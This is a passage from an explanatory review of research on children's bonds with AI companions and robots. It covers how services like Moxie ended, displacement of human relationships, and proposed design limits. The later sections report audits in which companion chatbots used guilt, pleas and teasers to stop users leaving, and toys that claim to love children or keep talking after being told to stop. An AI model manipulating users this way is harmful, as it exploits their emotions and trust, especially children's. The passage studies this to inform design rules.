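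To use OpenMoxie, owners had to install a final update while the servers were still running and then set up the software. Embodied offered no support for this and directed them to a Reddit forum. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots* warned that some owners might miss the update. *What Happens When Robots Die?*, an essay arguing for end-of-life standards in robotics, adds that many might be unable to finish the setup. Whether a child kept her companion may have depended on whether her parents were comfortable installing a server.

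According to Moxie Robots' *About Us*, Kush Taneja founded a new company in 2025 that acquired the rights to the robot. It offers to reactivate old robots for $39 a month, although about 5 per cent may have missed an essential update in 2022. The company did not receive Embodied's data and warns owners that "Moxie will NOT remember your child".

### The reading robot that families kept

A robot can also stop being useful while it is still in the home. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed 19 of the 20 Toronto families they had first studied four years earlier, in 2021. At the time of the first study, each family had a child aged three to six and had bought Luka, a tabletop robot that recognises picture books and reads them aloud. By the follow-up, the children were seven to ten and had outgrown the reading lessons, but 18 families still had the robot.

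Families used Luka much less after the first year. Some kept it as a reminder of how their child had learned to read, while others used it to play music or tell stories to a younger sibling. One mother called it the closest thing the family had to a pet, and eight children said it was like a friend or part of the family. Keeping it does not prove attachment, though. One parent said that getting rid of Luka would feel wrong, like throwing away a gift.

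Two of the children showed behavior closer to the markers of attachment. Eight-year-old Ella, who was anxious about the dark, took Luka to her room for stories or music because it made her feel as if someone was there. This is some evidence that Luka was a safe haven for her, although it comes from her mother. When his Luka ran out of power, nine-year-old Ethan cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" and calmed down only once it restarted. His distress may have come partly from the caregiving system, since he was worried about what the family had done to the robot.

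The family that no longer had its Luka robot had given it to a younger cousin when they moved to a smaller flat. Their daughter had stopped using it by the age of seven and agreed to pass it on. Her mother thought the girl had always seen it more as a tool than a friend.

This study is small and relies on the memories of families who chose to buy Luka, a reading robot, and were willing to discuss it again four years later. The paper is also inconsistent about which family gave Luka away. It identifies them as Family 15, but elsewhere describes the same family as displaying the robot under a nameplate the child had made.

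These children were able to lose interest in their own time. None of their Luka robots broke, and the basic functions worked without the maker's servers, even after software support ended. This may explain why the families remembered Luka fondly, while some Moxie owners posted videos of crying children. But children may also have formed different bonds with the two robots, because Luka mainly read books aloud while Moxie held open-ended conversations.

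### Adults whose chatbots changed

The evidence on companions that change, rather than shut down, comes mainly from adults. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed sexual role play from the app worldwide after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children's access to it. Chatbots that had flirted back now responded with "let's change the subject".

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts on Replika forums from that January and February. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The researchers found no similar shift towards negative posts at the same time in 2022 or after a different Replika update, so neither seasonal changes nor a general dislike of updates can explain the reaction.

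The researchers also asked 120 Replika users, whose average age was 51.5, to imagine that various things no longer existed. On a 100-point scale of expected mourning, Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Users also expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, car, voice assistant or game character. But they expected losing their favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika, which suggests that the mourning scores reflected more than annoyance at losing a useful product. The users were recruited through Replika's official forums, so their predictions may overstate how an ordinary user would feel.

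Some ChatGPT users grieved when OpenAI moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, quotes a user who wrote that their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". Others tried to preserve a companion's style by writing instructions for the new model. De Freitas reports that the Replika change provoked stronger signs of loss than the GPT-5 change. After both changes, users who saw the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

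These reactions may not carry over to children. Almost half of the people in the mourning survey saw Replika as a partner, and the 2023 change left some users feeling sexually rejected, which is not part of a six-year-old's friendship with a robot. Adults could also work out that a company had changed the software and complain to it, whereas a young child might think the robot was cross with her or had died. This could make the loss worse, but she may also have parents nearby to comfort her, while Replika's typical users include people with few offline friends. Teenagers who confide in companion chatbots may react more like these adults, but the adult studies cannot confirm this.

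### Would a restored companion be the same one?

When Moxie's servers closed, a family without OpenMoxie still had the robot's body, whereas a child who loses a companion chatbot has nothing left to hold. What the child lost depended on what she was attached to. A girl who sleeps with a talking bear because it is soft and smells of home may miss very little when it stops talking, but if she goes to it because it remembers her troubles, the silent bear may only remind her of what is missing. Parents could watch whether she still reaches for it after a nightmare.

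A child may not accept a companion restored from saved data as the same individual. In the copying-machine experiment, children rejected apparently perfect copies of their comfort objects. Children also doubted that a duplicated hamster would have the original's memories, especially if the original had a name. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) found that five- and six-year-olds thought events recorded by a digital camera were more likely to be copied than the hamster's memories.

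The camera result is especially relevant to AI companions because they store their memories as digital data. A child who sees Moxie as a machine may accept that a replacement can hold the old robot's memories, as a new camera can hold old photographs, but a child who has named the robot and thinks it has a mind may not, even if the company has copied the data perfectly. This is a prediction, since the researchers did not test robots.

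A reactivated Moxie has its original body but no memory of the child. De Freitas and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge whether someone is the same person more by moral character and personality than by memory. If children think the same way, a Moxie that acts as kind and silly as before might still seem like the same companion. But a seven-year-old who mentions her last birthday party and finds that Moxie has no record of it may think it is a different one.

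*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users experience an update as a loss when it changes several of the features by which they recognised the companion and they can no longer fit the changes into their picture of it. This could explain why some changes cause grief and others pass unnoticed, but different features may matter to children. Moxie Robots says that the robot and its tablet version share the "same soul, same memory", and that Moxie can be in only one place at a time. Two Moxies talking at once would make it harder for a child to see Moxie as one individual, but the company offers no evidence of how children understand this rule.

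People can also be left waiting for a companion that might be restored. Scientific American describes a man called Mike who lost his companion, Anne, when the Soulmate app closed in 2023. He told a researcher, "I hope she can come back". In the interview study *Beyond the taboo*, one vet argued that a pet's death teaches children to accept something they cannot change. Embodied told families that it was looking for a new home for Moxie but could not promise to find one, so parents couldn't say whether the goodbye was final.

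### Steps in a planned ending

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no companion platform had deliberately designed how its service would end. It recommends measures including advance notice, a clear explanation and a chance to say goodbye. The evidence for using these measures with children is indirect and mostly concerns adults, pets, Luka and the problems with Moxie's closure.

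1. The company tells parents well in advance and gives a firm date. Embodied's forecast of "within days" left families little time to prepare and then proved wrong. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* also describes evidence that some immediate reactions to a disruption were worse when users lacked support through the change. Nobody knows how much notice is best for a child, and a five-year-old may need less than her parents do.

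2. An adult explains what will stop, why, and whether it is permanent. Katherine Crawford, who led the pet study, said in Harvard Gazette's *Losing a pet can affect children's mental health, study finds* (2020) that a sympathetic person to talk to may be extremely helpful to a grieving child. The companion should not be the only source of the explanation, since Moxie told Heather they could keep chatting.

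3. The child says goodbye and helps to decide what happens to the body. Most of the Luka families kept the robot, and the girl who gave hers to a cousin had agreed to it. Zhao and McEwen suggest designing handover rituals, and mention that owners of Sony's Aibo in Japan have held funerals for their robot dogs. These examples show that people find such rituals meaningful, but not that they shorten a child's grief.

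4. The maker keeps some functions working without its servers. Luka's families could go on using it for music and stories. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that nobody could replicate Moxie's cloud services locally, yet within weeks it was preparing OpenMoxie. With an earlier start, it might have had time to make the software easier to install. Popular Science reports that consumer groups have asked the US Federal Trade Commission to look into devices that depend on a company's software. They want companies to guarantee minimum periods of support and to keep core functions working offline.

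5. The family chooses whether to save or delete the companion's records. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend chat exports that people can read, which might give an older child something to keep. For a child's private conversations, the parents may prefer deletion, and a teenager may not want her parents to read them at all.

6. Any successor says plainly what it does and does not remember. Moxie Robots does this for parents, who then have to decide how to prepare the child. The hamster study gives a reason not to promise that the old friend has returned, because a child may reject even a faithful copy.

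Poonsiriwong and colleagues also recommend "sunset modes", which wind a companion down gradually. The Luka study suggests that a gradual ending can be gentle, but the children in that study lost interest while the robot stayed much the same. A companion that became colder or forgot more each week might upset a child the way the Replika update upset adults. It would probably be safer to keep the character the same and make conversations shorter or less frequent.

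Researchers who lend robots to families could test these steps, since they have to collect the robots when a study ends anyway. They could give a randomly chosen group of families a date, an explanation and a farewell, and collect the robot from the others in the usual way. Parents could then record their child's sleep, mood and requests for the robot over the following month.

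## Whether AI companions replace people and animals

Losing an AI companion would matter most to a child who relied on it instead of people. In *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, Rosalsky (2026) reports a child-development expert's warning that AI toys could displace the human relationships children need most. This could happen in at least three ways, and each would need different evidence.

An AI companion may take up time that a child would otherwise spend with others, as when a seven-year-old talks to a robot from four o'clock until six instead of playing with her brother. She may also turn to the robot for comfort, telling it about a bad day and never mentioning it to her mother. Or she may get less practice in dealing with other people's needs, because a robot can be designed never to ask for a turn, act bored or sulk.

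One of these losses can occur without the others. A fourteen-year-old who messages a chatbot for ten minutes before bed takes hardly any time from his family, but he might otherwise have used those ten minutes to tell his father that he was being bullied. A four-year-old may play with a talking bear all afternoon and still run to her mother whenever she grazes her knee.

### How substitution might work

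Displacement is the simplest mechanism. A child who spends more time and attention on a companion has less left for other things. Whether she gives people less depends on what the companion replaces. If she spends an hour with a robot instead of watching cartoons, she takes no time away from her family.

A child might also turn to a machine because people take more effort. Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, worries that some children will prefer a robot's predictable company and bond less well with parents and friends. Some already prefer the simpler company of animals or books. If this is right, the expectations a child forms with a robot matter as much as the hours she spends with it. For example, she may start to find a friend unreasonable for insisting on choosing the game.

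De Freitas proposes a third route, through the caregiving system. A girl who thinks her robot is lonely may give it attention she would otherwise have given her baby brother or her rabbit. If so, feeling responsible for the companion should predict substitution even after researchers control for how much comfort the user seeks from it. De Freitas cites no study that has tested this prediction.

AI companions may also do children good. A boy with nobody to talk to after school loses no company by talking to a robot, and a shy girl could rehearse asking to join a game. Psychologists use the term social compensation for lonely people's use of technology to make up for what their relationships lack. Compensation is hard to tell apart from displacement because in both, children who use companions heavily would see less of other people. The difference is whether the isolation began before or after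 the child started using the companion.

### The robot nanny debate

Much of the argument about machines and attachment goes back to a 2010 issue of the journal *Interaction Studies*. Its main article, Sharkey and Sharkey's *The crying shame of robot nannies*, discussed robots that companies in Japan and South Korea were developing to mind children while their parents were busy.

Sharkey and Sharkey argued that a sensitive carer responds to the cause of a child's distress. A robot may detect that a child is crying and respond at once, but a child who has lost a toy needs a different response from a child whom somebody has hurt. They expected robots to miss the cause, as the mothers of insecurely attached babies often did in Ainsworth's research. Gabbo made this kind of mistake when it replied cheerfully to the child who said "I'm sad". Sharkey and Sharkey concluded that a child left mostly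 with a robot would at best become insecurely attached to it, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

They also drew on Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys raised with cloth mothers. The monkeys explored more bravely when their cloth mothers were nearby, but they still grew up rocking, clutching themselves and behaving oddly with other monkeys. Infants whose cloth mother swung from the ceiling developed more normally, and those raised with dogs did better still. An infant can therefore be attached to an object that does not give it what it needs. But these monkeys had no real mother, while a child with an AI toy normally has parents.

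Sharkey and Sharkey limited their claim to near-exclusive care by robots, mainly of children up to five. They thought occasional use might do no more harm than a few hours of television, especially if the child was securely attached to a person. They had no direct evidence, since it would be unethical to leave children in a robot's care for months to see what happened. Their most vivid examples are customer reviews of a Hello Kitty robot. One parent wrote that a little boy "hardly even talks to me at all" and no longer asked to go to the park. They could not confirm that the reviews were genuine, and this one may be a joke.

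Bryson replied that they had exaggerated the danger, because parents would see that robots were much like television and would not expect them to provide enough care on their own. Bryson also predicted that companies, fearing lawsuits, would play down what their robots could do and sell them as toys or monitoring devices. Companies now sell talking companions as toys, but they also present them as friends rather than playing down what they can do.

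In *Strange Carers*, Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt gave the reply most relevant to today's toys. They compared a parent and a part-time robot to a doctor and a nurse, with the parent deciding on the overall plan of care and the robot handing back control when something goes wrong. They thought a child might get to know the robot and even retreat to it when upset, but expected her attachment to stay with the parent, whose care would matter more for her later development. They worried more about parents using the robot selfishly, because an older child might sense that her parents were unavailable. If so, a parent's behaviour after the toy arrives deserves as much attention as the child's.

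Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, summarise the other replies. Zoll and Spielhagen thought that even part-time care by a robot could affect attachment, because a robot, unlike a television, invites a relationship by interacting with the child. Movellan, one of the QRIO researchers, urged caution only for babies under 12 months. Ruiz-del-Solar set the limit at five and thought a robot could keep older children company if they would otherwise be home alone. Nobody had tested either limit. Petters and colleagues, by contrast, thought a carer's job became harder for a robot as the child grew and needed explanations as well as protection.

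Sharkey and Sharkey accepted that robots were more likely to enter childcare gradually than through bold advertising. Whitby had described parents who start with strict limits and relax them under pressure from long working hours. Melson, who led the comparison of AIBO with a living dog, added that a robot could reduce the time children spend with people without ever becoming their main carer. That worry fits the toys now on sale better than the original worry about robots as main carers. The debate provides good reasons not to leave a toddler in a machine's care, but it barely covers the case of a six-year-old who talks to an AI bear for half an hour after school.

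### Kahn's argument about moral development

Kahn was concerned with what children learn from give and take. When two children share a swing, each learns that the other wants a turn too, and many psychologists think that ideas of fairness grow out of such exchanges. Preschoolers also tried to start these exchanges with AIBO, but Kahn and colleagues supposed that moral relationships with robotic pets would be impoverished.

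A robot has no welfare to care about. A man may cry when a truck tows away the car he has owned for decades, but he has projected a personality onto it, and he first had to learn about personalities from living beings. A robot also reproduces only part of what a living companion does. If it takes up some of the time a child would spend with people and animals, she may miss lessons that only they can teach.

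The first reason does not show harm. Children also project feelings onto teddy bears, and those who keep a comfort object past infancy seem as well adjusted as others. Most children with a robot also have a family to teach them what feelings are. The second reason is stronger, but it depends on replacement happening, which the AIBO study did not measure.

Evidence on what children practise with machines is mixed. Results from the ultimatum game suggest that children can practise fair exchange with a robot. But when the Washington children insulted their AI toys, the toys stayed friendly, whereas a classmate would probably have walked off or told a teacher. Neither study tracked how the children later treated people or animals, so Kahn's argument remains a reasonable hypothesis.

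Parents usually decide whether a robot takes the place of a pet. A family may buy a robot dog because a real one is expensive or the landlord forbids it. The robot replaces a pet only if the family would otherwise have got one. In that case, the child loses the walks, the feeding and perhaps the quicker recovery from stress that some studies found with living dogs. A child who has both may engage with the living animal at least as much as with the robot, as children did in Melson's short sessions with AIBO. But AIBO could not talk, so this may not hold for companions that can.

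### What teenagers report

The most quoted figures come from Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers. According to De Freitas, 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month and 13 per cent used one daily. A third had at some point discussed a serious matter with an AI companion instead of a person. Thirty-one per cent found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with human friends.

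The finding about serious conversations comes closest to showing replacement, but a teenager needs only one such conversation to be counted. A girl who asks a chatbot whether she might be pregnant may still tell her sister later, and without the chatbot she might have told nobody. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, describe the survey as showing that a third of teenagers "prefer to talk with AI about personal problems", which is a stronger claim than that they have done so at least once.

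The survey also questioned teenagers at a single point in time. To show that companions replace people, researchers would need to know how often teenagers saw friends or confided in their parents before and after they began using a companion, and compare the change with that in similar teenagers who never started. Teenagers who already have few friends may well choose a chatbot more often, so finding that frequent users have fewer friends would not show that chatbots were the cause.

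A later sample suggests that young people start using AI companions early. Kim and colleagues recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, for an online experiment that they registered in July 2025. Fifty-eight per cent of the young people had used a companion app such as Character.AI, Replika or Chai. This figure may be too high for young Americans in general, because the families came from a website that recruits people for online research and 52 per cent of the parents had used companion apps.

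### Trials and panels with adults

The evidence on adults is better because researchers have assigned them to use chatbots or followed them over time. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or writing a one-sentence journal entry.

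Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to the University of British Columbia's own account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop in loneliness at about 9 per cent. One possible reason is that a classmate can become a friend or introduce you to others. Another, which the psychologist Nicholas Epley offers in Fortune (2026), is that a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person.

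This is consistent with the experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. De Freitas reports that people in a week-long study felt better after each session, but the benefit did not build up over the days. A chatbot may therefore help someone through a lonely evening without making her less lonely by the end of the month. She would be worse off if it replaced a classmate. Li's trial doesn't show whether chatbots replace classmates, because the researchers decided whom each student texted.

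A trial by Guingrich and Graziano comes closer to testing replacement. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. De Freitas reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loniness, social health or relationships with other people. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with others, but this was their own judgment. The results might differ for people who choose to talk to a companion for hours, rather than being assigned to use one.

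*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites longitudinal experimental work in which people who used a chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Participants in such studies choose how much to chat, so heavier use could be a cause or a result of these differences. De Freitas points out that two of the most prominent studies of this question, a four-week trial and a 12-month panel, had no comparison group without AI.

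The most detailed evidence on time spent with people comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how much the chatbot was part of users' daily lives, and how much users turned to it for company and confided in it.

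On all three measures, people who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The links were weak. When chatbot use was more intense by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, time with others was lower by 0.17 standard deviations on average. The indirect link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, through less time with others, was only about 0.02 standard deviations.

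Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement. But they asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. Adults who had always seen few people, and chatted more with AI because of it, would produce the same result. The study also lost 63 per cent of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure between those who stayed and those who dropped out, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

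None of these studies followed children, whose social lives are largely arranged by parents and schools. A nine-year-old who would rather stay at home with her robot still has to go to school and eat dinner with her family. This may keep her from withdrawing the way an adult living alone can, though teenagers have more freedom to withdraw.

### Who may be most affected

Lonely children have the most to gain from extra company and perhaps the most to lose. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 11- to 15-year-olds read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose group had ignored their ideas. One chatbot was warm and said "I'm always here to listen to you", while the other was supportive but said that AI has no feelings. Of the children who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, two-thirds chose the warm one and 14 per cent chose the other.

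Participants who preferred the warm chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one. They also had poorer family relationships, as rated by a parent, scoring 46.6 against 51.9 on a scale where the average is 50 and most people score between 40 and 60. Both scores are ordinary, so the warm chatbot did not appeal only to children in serious trouble. Those who preferred it also had poorer relationships with other young people than those who liked both chatbots equally. However, the participants read conversations instead of having them, and preferring a chatbot does not mean replacing anyone with it. In the conversations, the warm chatbot even encouraged the student to tell the group how they felt.

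Autistic children might especially welcome a machine's predictability, if Bryson is right about why some children would prefer robots. That predictability could make conversation less stressful to practise, or it could make other children seem more tiring by comparison. Only 15 of the young people in Kim's sample had an autism diagnosis, too few to show which is more likely. Designers have built Moxie and other products with autistic children in mind, so researchers could compare children who own one with similar children who do not.

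**Very young children** depend the most on sensitive care and have the least say in whom they spend time with. A two-year-old cannot phone a friend or decide to visit her grandmother. If a talking toy reduces her time with people, it is probably because an adult uses it to keep her busy. She is also less able than an eight-year-old to explain what is wrong when the toy misunderstands her.

**Insecurely attached children** may turn to objects because people have let them down. De Freitas cites research in which people were more likely to become attached to objects when those close to them seemed unreliable. Beetz's stress test suggests that some insecurely attached children may accept comfort more easily from an animal than from a person. It is unknown whether a machine could also comfort them, or whether this would make it easier or harder for them to approach people afterwards. Children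 who are secure with their parents can also be very close to the family dog.

### A trial that would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether AI toys replace people and animals by randomly giving families an AI toy, the same toy with its voice switched off, or no toy. They could isolate the effect of conversation by comparing the talking toy with the silent one, and measure the effect of any new soft toy by comparing the silent toy with no toy. A comparison between the talking toy and no toy would show parents what to expect if they bought one.

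The trial should last at least six months so that the novelty can wear off. For a week before the toys arrive, each child could wear a small recorder that logs how long she talks with adults and other children, without storing any words. Repeating this after one, three and six months would show whether time with people changed, using a before-and-after measure that the adult panel lacked.

To measure comfort-seeking, parents could note whom or what the child went to first after each fall, nightmare or quarrel, who else was available and whether she calmed down. Parents would know whether their child's toy talked, which might bias their notes. To test how she responds to other people's needs, researchers could film her sharing a game with a sibling or friend while the toy is out of the room. Observers who don't know which group she was in could then score the film. Families should also record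 who feeds and plays with any pet.

The different explanations predict different results:

| If this explanation is right | Children with the talking toy should, compared with the other groups |
|---|---|
| The toy displaces people | Spend fewer minutes with family and friends |
| The child avoids friction | Give up sooner when another child disagrees with them |
| The child redirects her care | Do less for siblings and pets, especially if they worry about the toy |
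| The toy fills a gap | Spend less time alone or watching television, but as much time with people |
| The toy gives practice | Join in and take turns more easily with other children |

Such a trial would need nearly 1,200 children, about 390 in each of three groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Researchers could use fewer children if they measured each child beforehand, but they would need more to find out whether lonely or autistic children respond differently. They should also record how much time parents spend with the child, since Petters and colleagues expected that to matter more than the robot.

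Starting the trial with six- to eight-year-olds would avoid the ages at which Common Sense Media advises against AI toys altogether, but it wouldn't test Sharkey and Sharkey's main worry, which is about children under five. An ethics committee might allow a shorter trial with younger children if a parent stayed in the room, but the parent's presence would make it harder to see whether the toy took the parent's place.

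A study of teenagers would need a different design, because a chatbot can still type with its voice switched off, and one that never replies is not a companion. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a chatbot companion and ask a randomly chosen half to stop for a month. If the chatbot had been replacing time with people, some of the freed time should go to friends and family. If it all went to videos, the chatbot had probably been replacing other screen time. Teenagers who rely on a chatbot when distressed should have another source of support before they stop.

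## Which design limits the evidence supports

No study has shown that AI companions replace children's relationships with people, so the fear that they do is not enough to determine how companies should design them. Individual features are easier to judge because researchers have measured how some of them affect what children or adults feel and do, and a tester can often check in an afternoon whether a toy has them.

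The more a child would lose from a design limit, the more evidence the limit needs. If an AI teddy bear stops begging a girl to stay at bedtime, she loses nothing of value, even if the begging turns out to have been harmless. Removing the bear's memory takes more from her, because she can no longer continue last night's story. It makes sense to start with the smallest change that would prevent the harm and to ask for stronger evidence before going further.

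### Claims of love and friendship

One early years practitioner, quoted by the University of Cambridge, worried about children's relationships with a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't". *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, argues that a robot may gradually lead a child to believe they are forming a relationship, when the robot is incapable of one. Neither source measured how often children believe this.

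In the closest test with young people, Kim and colleagues asked 11- to 15-year-olds to read a warm conversation with a chatbot and a plainer one. The warm chatbot said "I care" and "I've got your back no matter what happens". On five-point scales, the readers rated it higher than the plain one for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). Style accounted for about a quarter of the relevant variation in closeness but only about 2 per cent in trust.

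Kim and colleagues conclude that the young people found the two styles similarly helpful. The warm chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the plain one 3.88, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). But this difference was larger in points than the difference in trust, so the result is weak evidence that a plain chatbot helps just as much.

The conversations also differed in style as well as honesty. The plain chatbot avoided the word "I" and cited research, while the warm one called the student brave. The experiment did not include a chatbot that sympathised with the student and praised them without claiming to care. The results are therefore a reason to limit promises of devotion, but not to make a companion cold. Among parents who expressed a view, 53 per cent preferred the warm chatbot for their child and 29 per cent preferred the plain one.

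A modest rule would let a toy be kind but not claim, outside a game, to love the child or be a real friend. If a four-year-old says "I love you", the toy could thank her, say that toys can't love people and offer another story. Some children may still feel rebuffed, and Gabbo's reply about following the guidelines shows how badly a company can handle this. The rule should also allow pretend play, so that a bear playing a pirate's loyal first mate doesn't have to stop and explain that it's a toy.

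Testers could check compliance by saying a fixed list of affectionate phrases to the toy many times, in different voices, and counting the replies that break the rule. They should also check the packaging, because a box marked "your new best friend" would undermine a toy's statements that it is not a friend.

### Claims to have feelings

Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot’s Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, tested whether children lose affection for a robot when they learn that it feels nothing. The study included 144 children aged eight and nine at Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with the robot Nao, which mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced.

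The robot, Nao, said exactly the same things to every child, and an adult sitting beside them interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she explained what Nao lacked, such as intelligence, emotions and self-awareness. For example, after the story she said that the story had been put into Nao's computer beforehand. With the other children, she talked for just as long about other things, such as the dragons and wizards in fairy tales.

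| Mean rating (1–5) | Children told what the robot lacks | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| The robot seems alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| The robot seems humanlike | 2.22 | 3.53 |
| The robot is similar to me | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness to the robot | 3.75 | 3.89 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in closeness. The children given the explanations evidently understood them, or at least remembered them, but felt almost as close to the robot as the other children did. However, the study could easily have missed a small effect, because it was designed to detect differences of about 0.5 standard deviations and the difference in closeness was only about 0.2.

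In *Transparent robots* (2023), a later Amsterdam experiment with 276 children aged eight to ten, the robot itself explained that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. This time both closeness and trust fell, partly because the children anthropomorphized the robot less. Children may take this information more seriously when it comes from the robot, or the larger sample may have revealed an effect that the first experiment missed.

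Showing children how a robot works may do less to limit their attachment to it. For *The wizard and I* (2022), van Straten, Peter and Kühne let some of 168 children aged seven to ten know that a person was controlling the robot Nao. These children saw the robot as less humanlike and less independent, but felt as close to it and trusted it as much as the other children did.

All three experiments measured feelings after a single meeting, none included a child under seven, and none tested for attachment. But they suggest that a robot can give children accurate information about itself without losing all of their affection. A modest fall in trust may even be desirable while these toys misunderstand children so often.

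A rule about words would not cover non-verbal cues or caretaking tasks. The exploratory study *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025) found that non-verbal cues seemed to be enough to prompt empathy-like behaviour in children towards a robot. Giving children a robot to look after may also bring them closer to it. In *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022), children whose caretaking tasks were meant to build a connection chose circles indicating greater closeness than children whose tasks were practical (4.0 against 2.6), but only about ten children took part. In Flanagan's larger experiment with the robot Misty, sounding scared alone did not make children feel closer to it.

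The case for limiting an AI companion's claims to have feelings rests more on honesty than on the claims' power to create a bond. A companion should answer truthfully when a child sincerely asks whether it gets sad, and should never volunteer that it is lonely or has missed the child. It could keep its expressive eyes and voice, which help children follow a story, and characters in its stories could still be sad. These limits would make the toy slightly less lifelike. To check compliance, a tester could ask "Are you sad when I'm at school?" in several ways, both at the start of a conversation and an hour into it.

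### Pleas, guilt and teasers at goodbye

The best experimental evidence concerns what a companion does when its user tries to leave, though all of it comes from adults. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

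The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o, a language model, play a user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times with each app. Two people independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
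| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.ai | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31 per cent. The researchers wrote the 1,200 farewells that the abstract calls "real". The audit also cannot show that a company planned any particular reply. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been written to be clingy.

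To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults (average age 42) chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The effect size *d* in the table is the difference from the plain goodbye, in standard deviations.

| Jessie's reply | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Effect on time (*d*) |
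|---|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | – |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 1.02 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 0.52 |
| Complaining that the user had not answered | 55.1 | 1.46 | 0.60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

All five tactics kept people talking. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14-fold, although the averages for messages sent give a ratio of nearly 16. The most effective reply kept people in the conversation about 80 seconds longer. The teaser made people curious, and anger helped explain why they sent more messages after each of the five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Guilt did not explain any of the effects either, perhaps because people had met the chatbot only a quarter of an hour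 earlier.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the five tactics. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered politely. A six-year-old who has learned not to walk away while someone is talking might find it even harder to leave, but nobody has tested this. De Freitas predicts that the tactics will work better on users who are more attached to the companion. In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but both conversations were short, so this doesn't settle whether attachment matters.

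Companies cannot rely on complaints to identify which tactics to drop. Among 1,137 adults who read an app's replies to a user saying goodbye, those who saw it pretend to restrain the user or claim to need them were much more inclined to stop using such an app than those who saw a neutral goodbye. A teaser to keep the user chatting made no difference, although it had been the most effective at keeping people from leaving, and a rule against guilt-tripping would not cover it either.

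It would be better for a rule to state what a companion may do after a goodbye. It could give one short reply containing no question, plea or new topic, and then stay silent until the child speaks again. Because the child would lose almost nothing, the evidence from adults is enough to justify this rule for children. Flourish's results suggest that it is feasible.

To check it, testers would need to repeat the audit with goodbyes that children use, such as "Mummy says bed" or "night night, bear". They should not rely on the official shutdown phrase, because Elias's toy kept talking after he told it to go to bed. Even if a toy makes no mistakes in 200 goodbyes, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

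### Memory of the child

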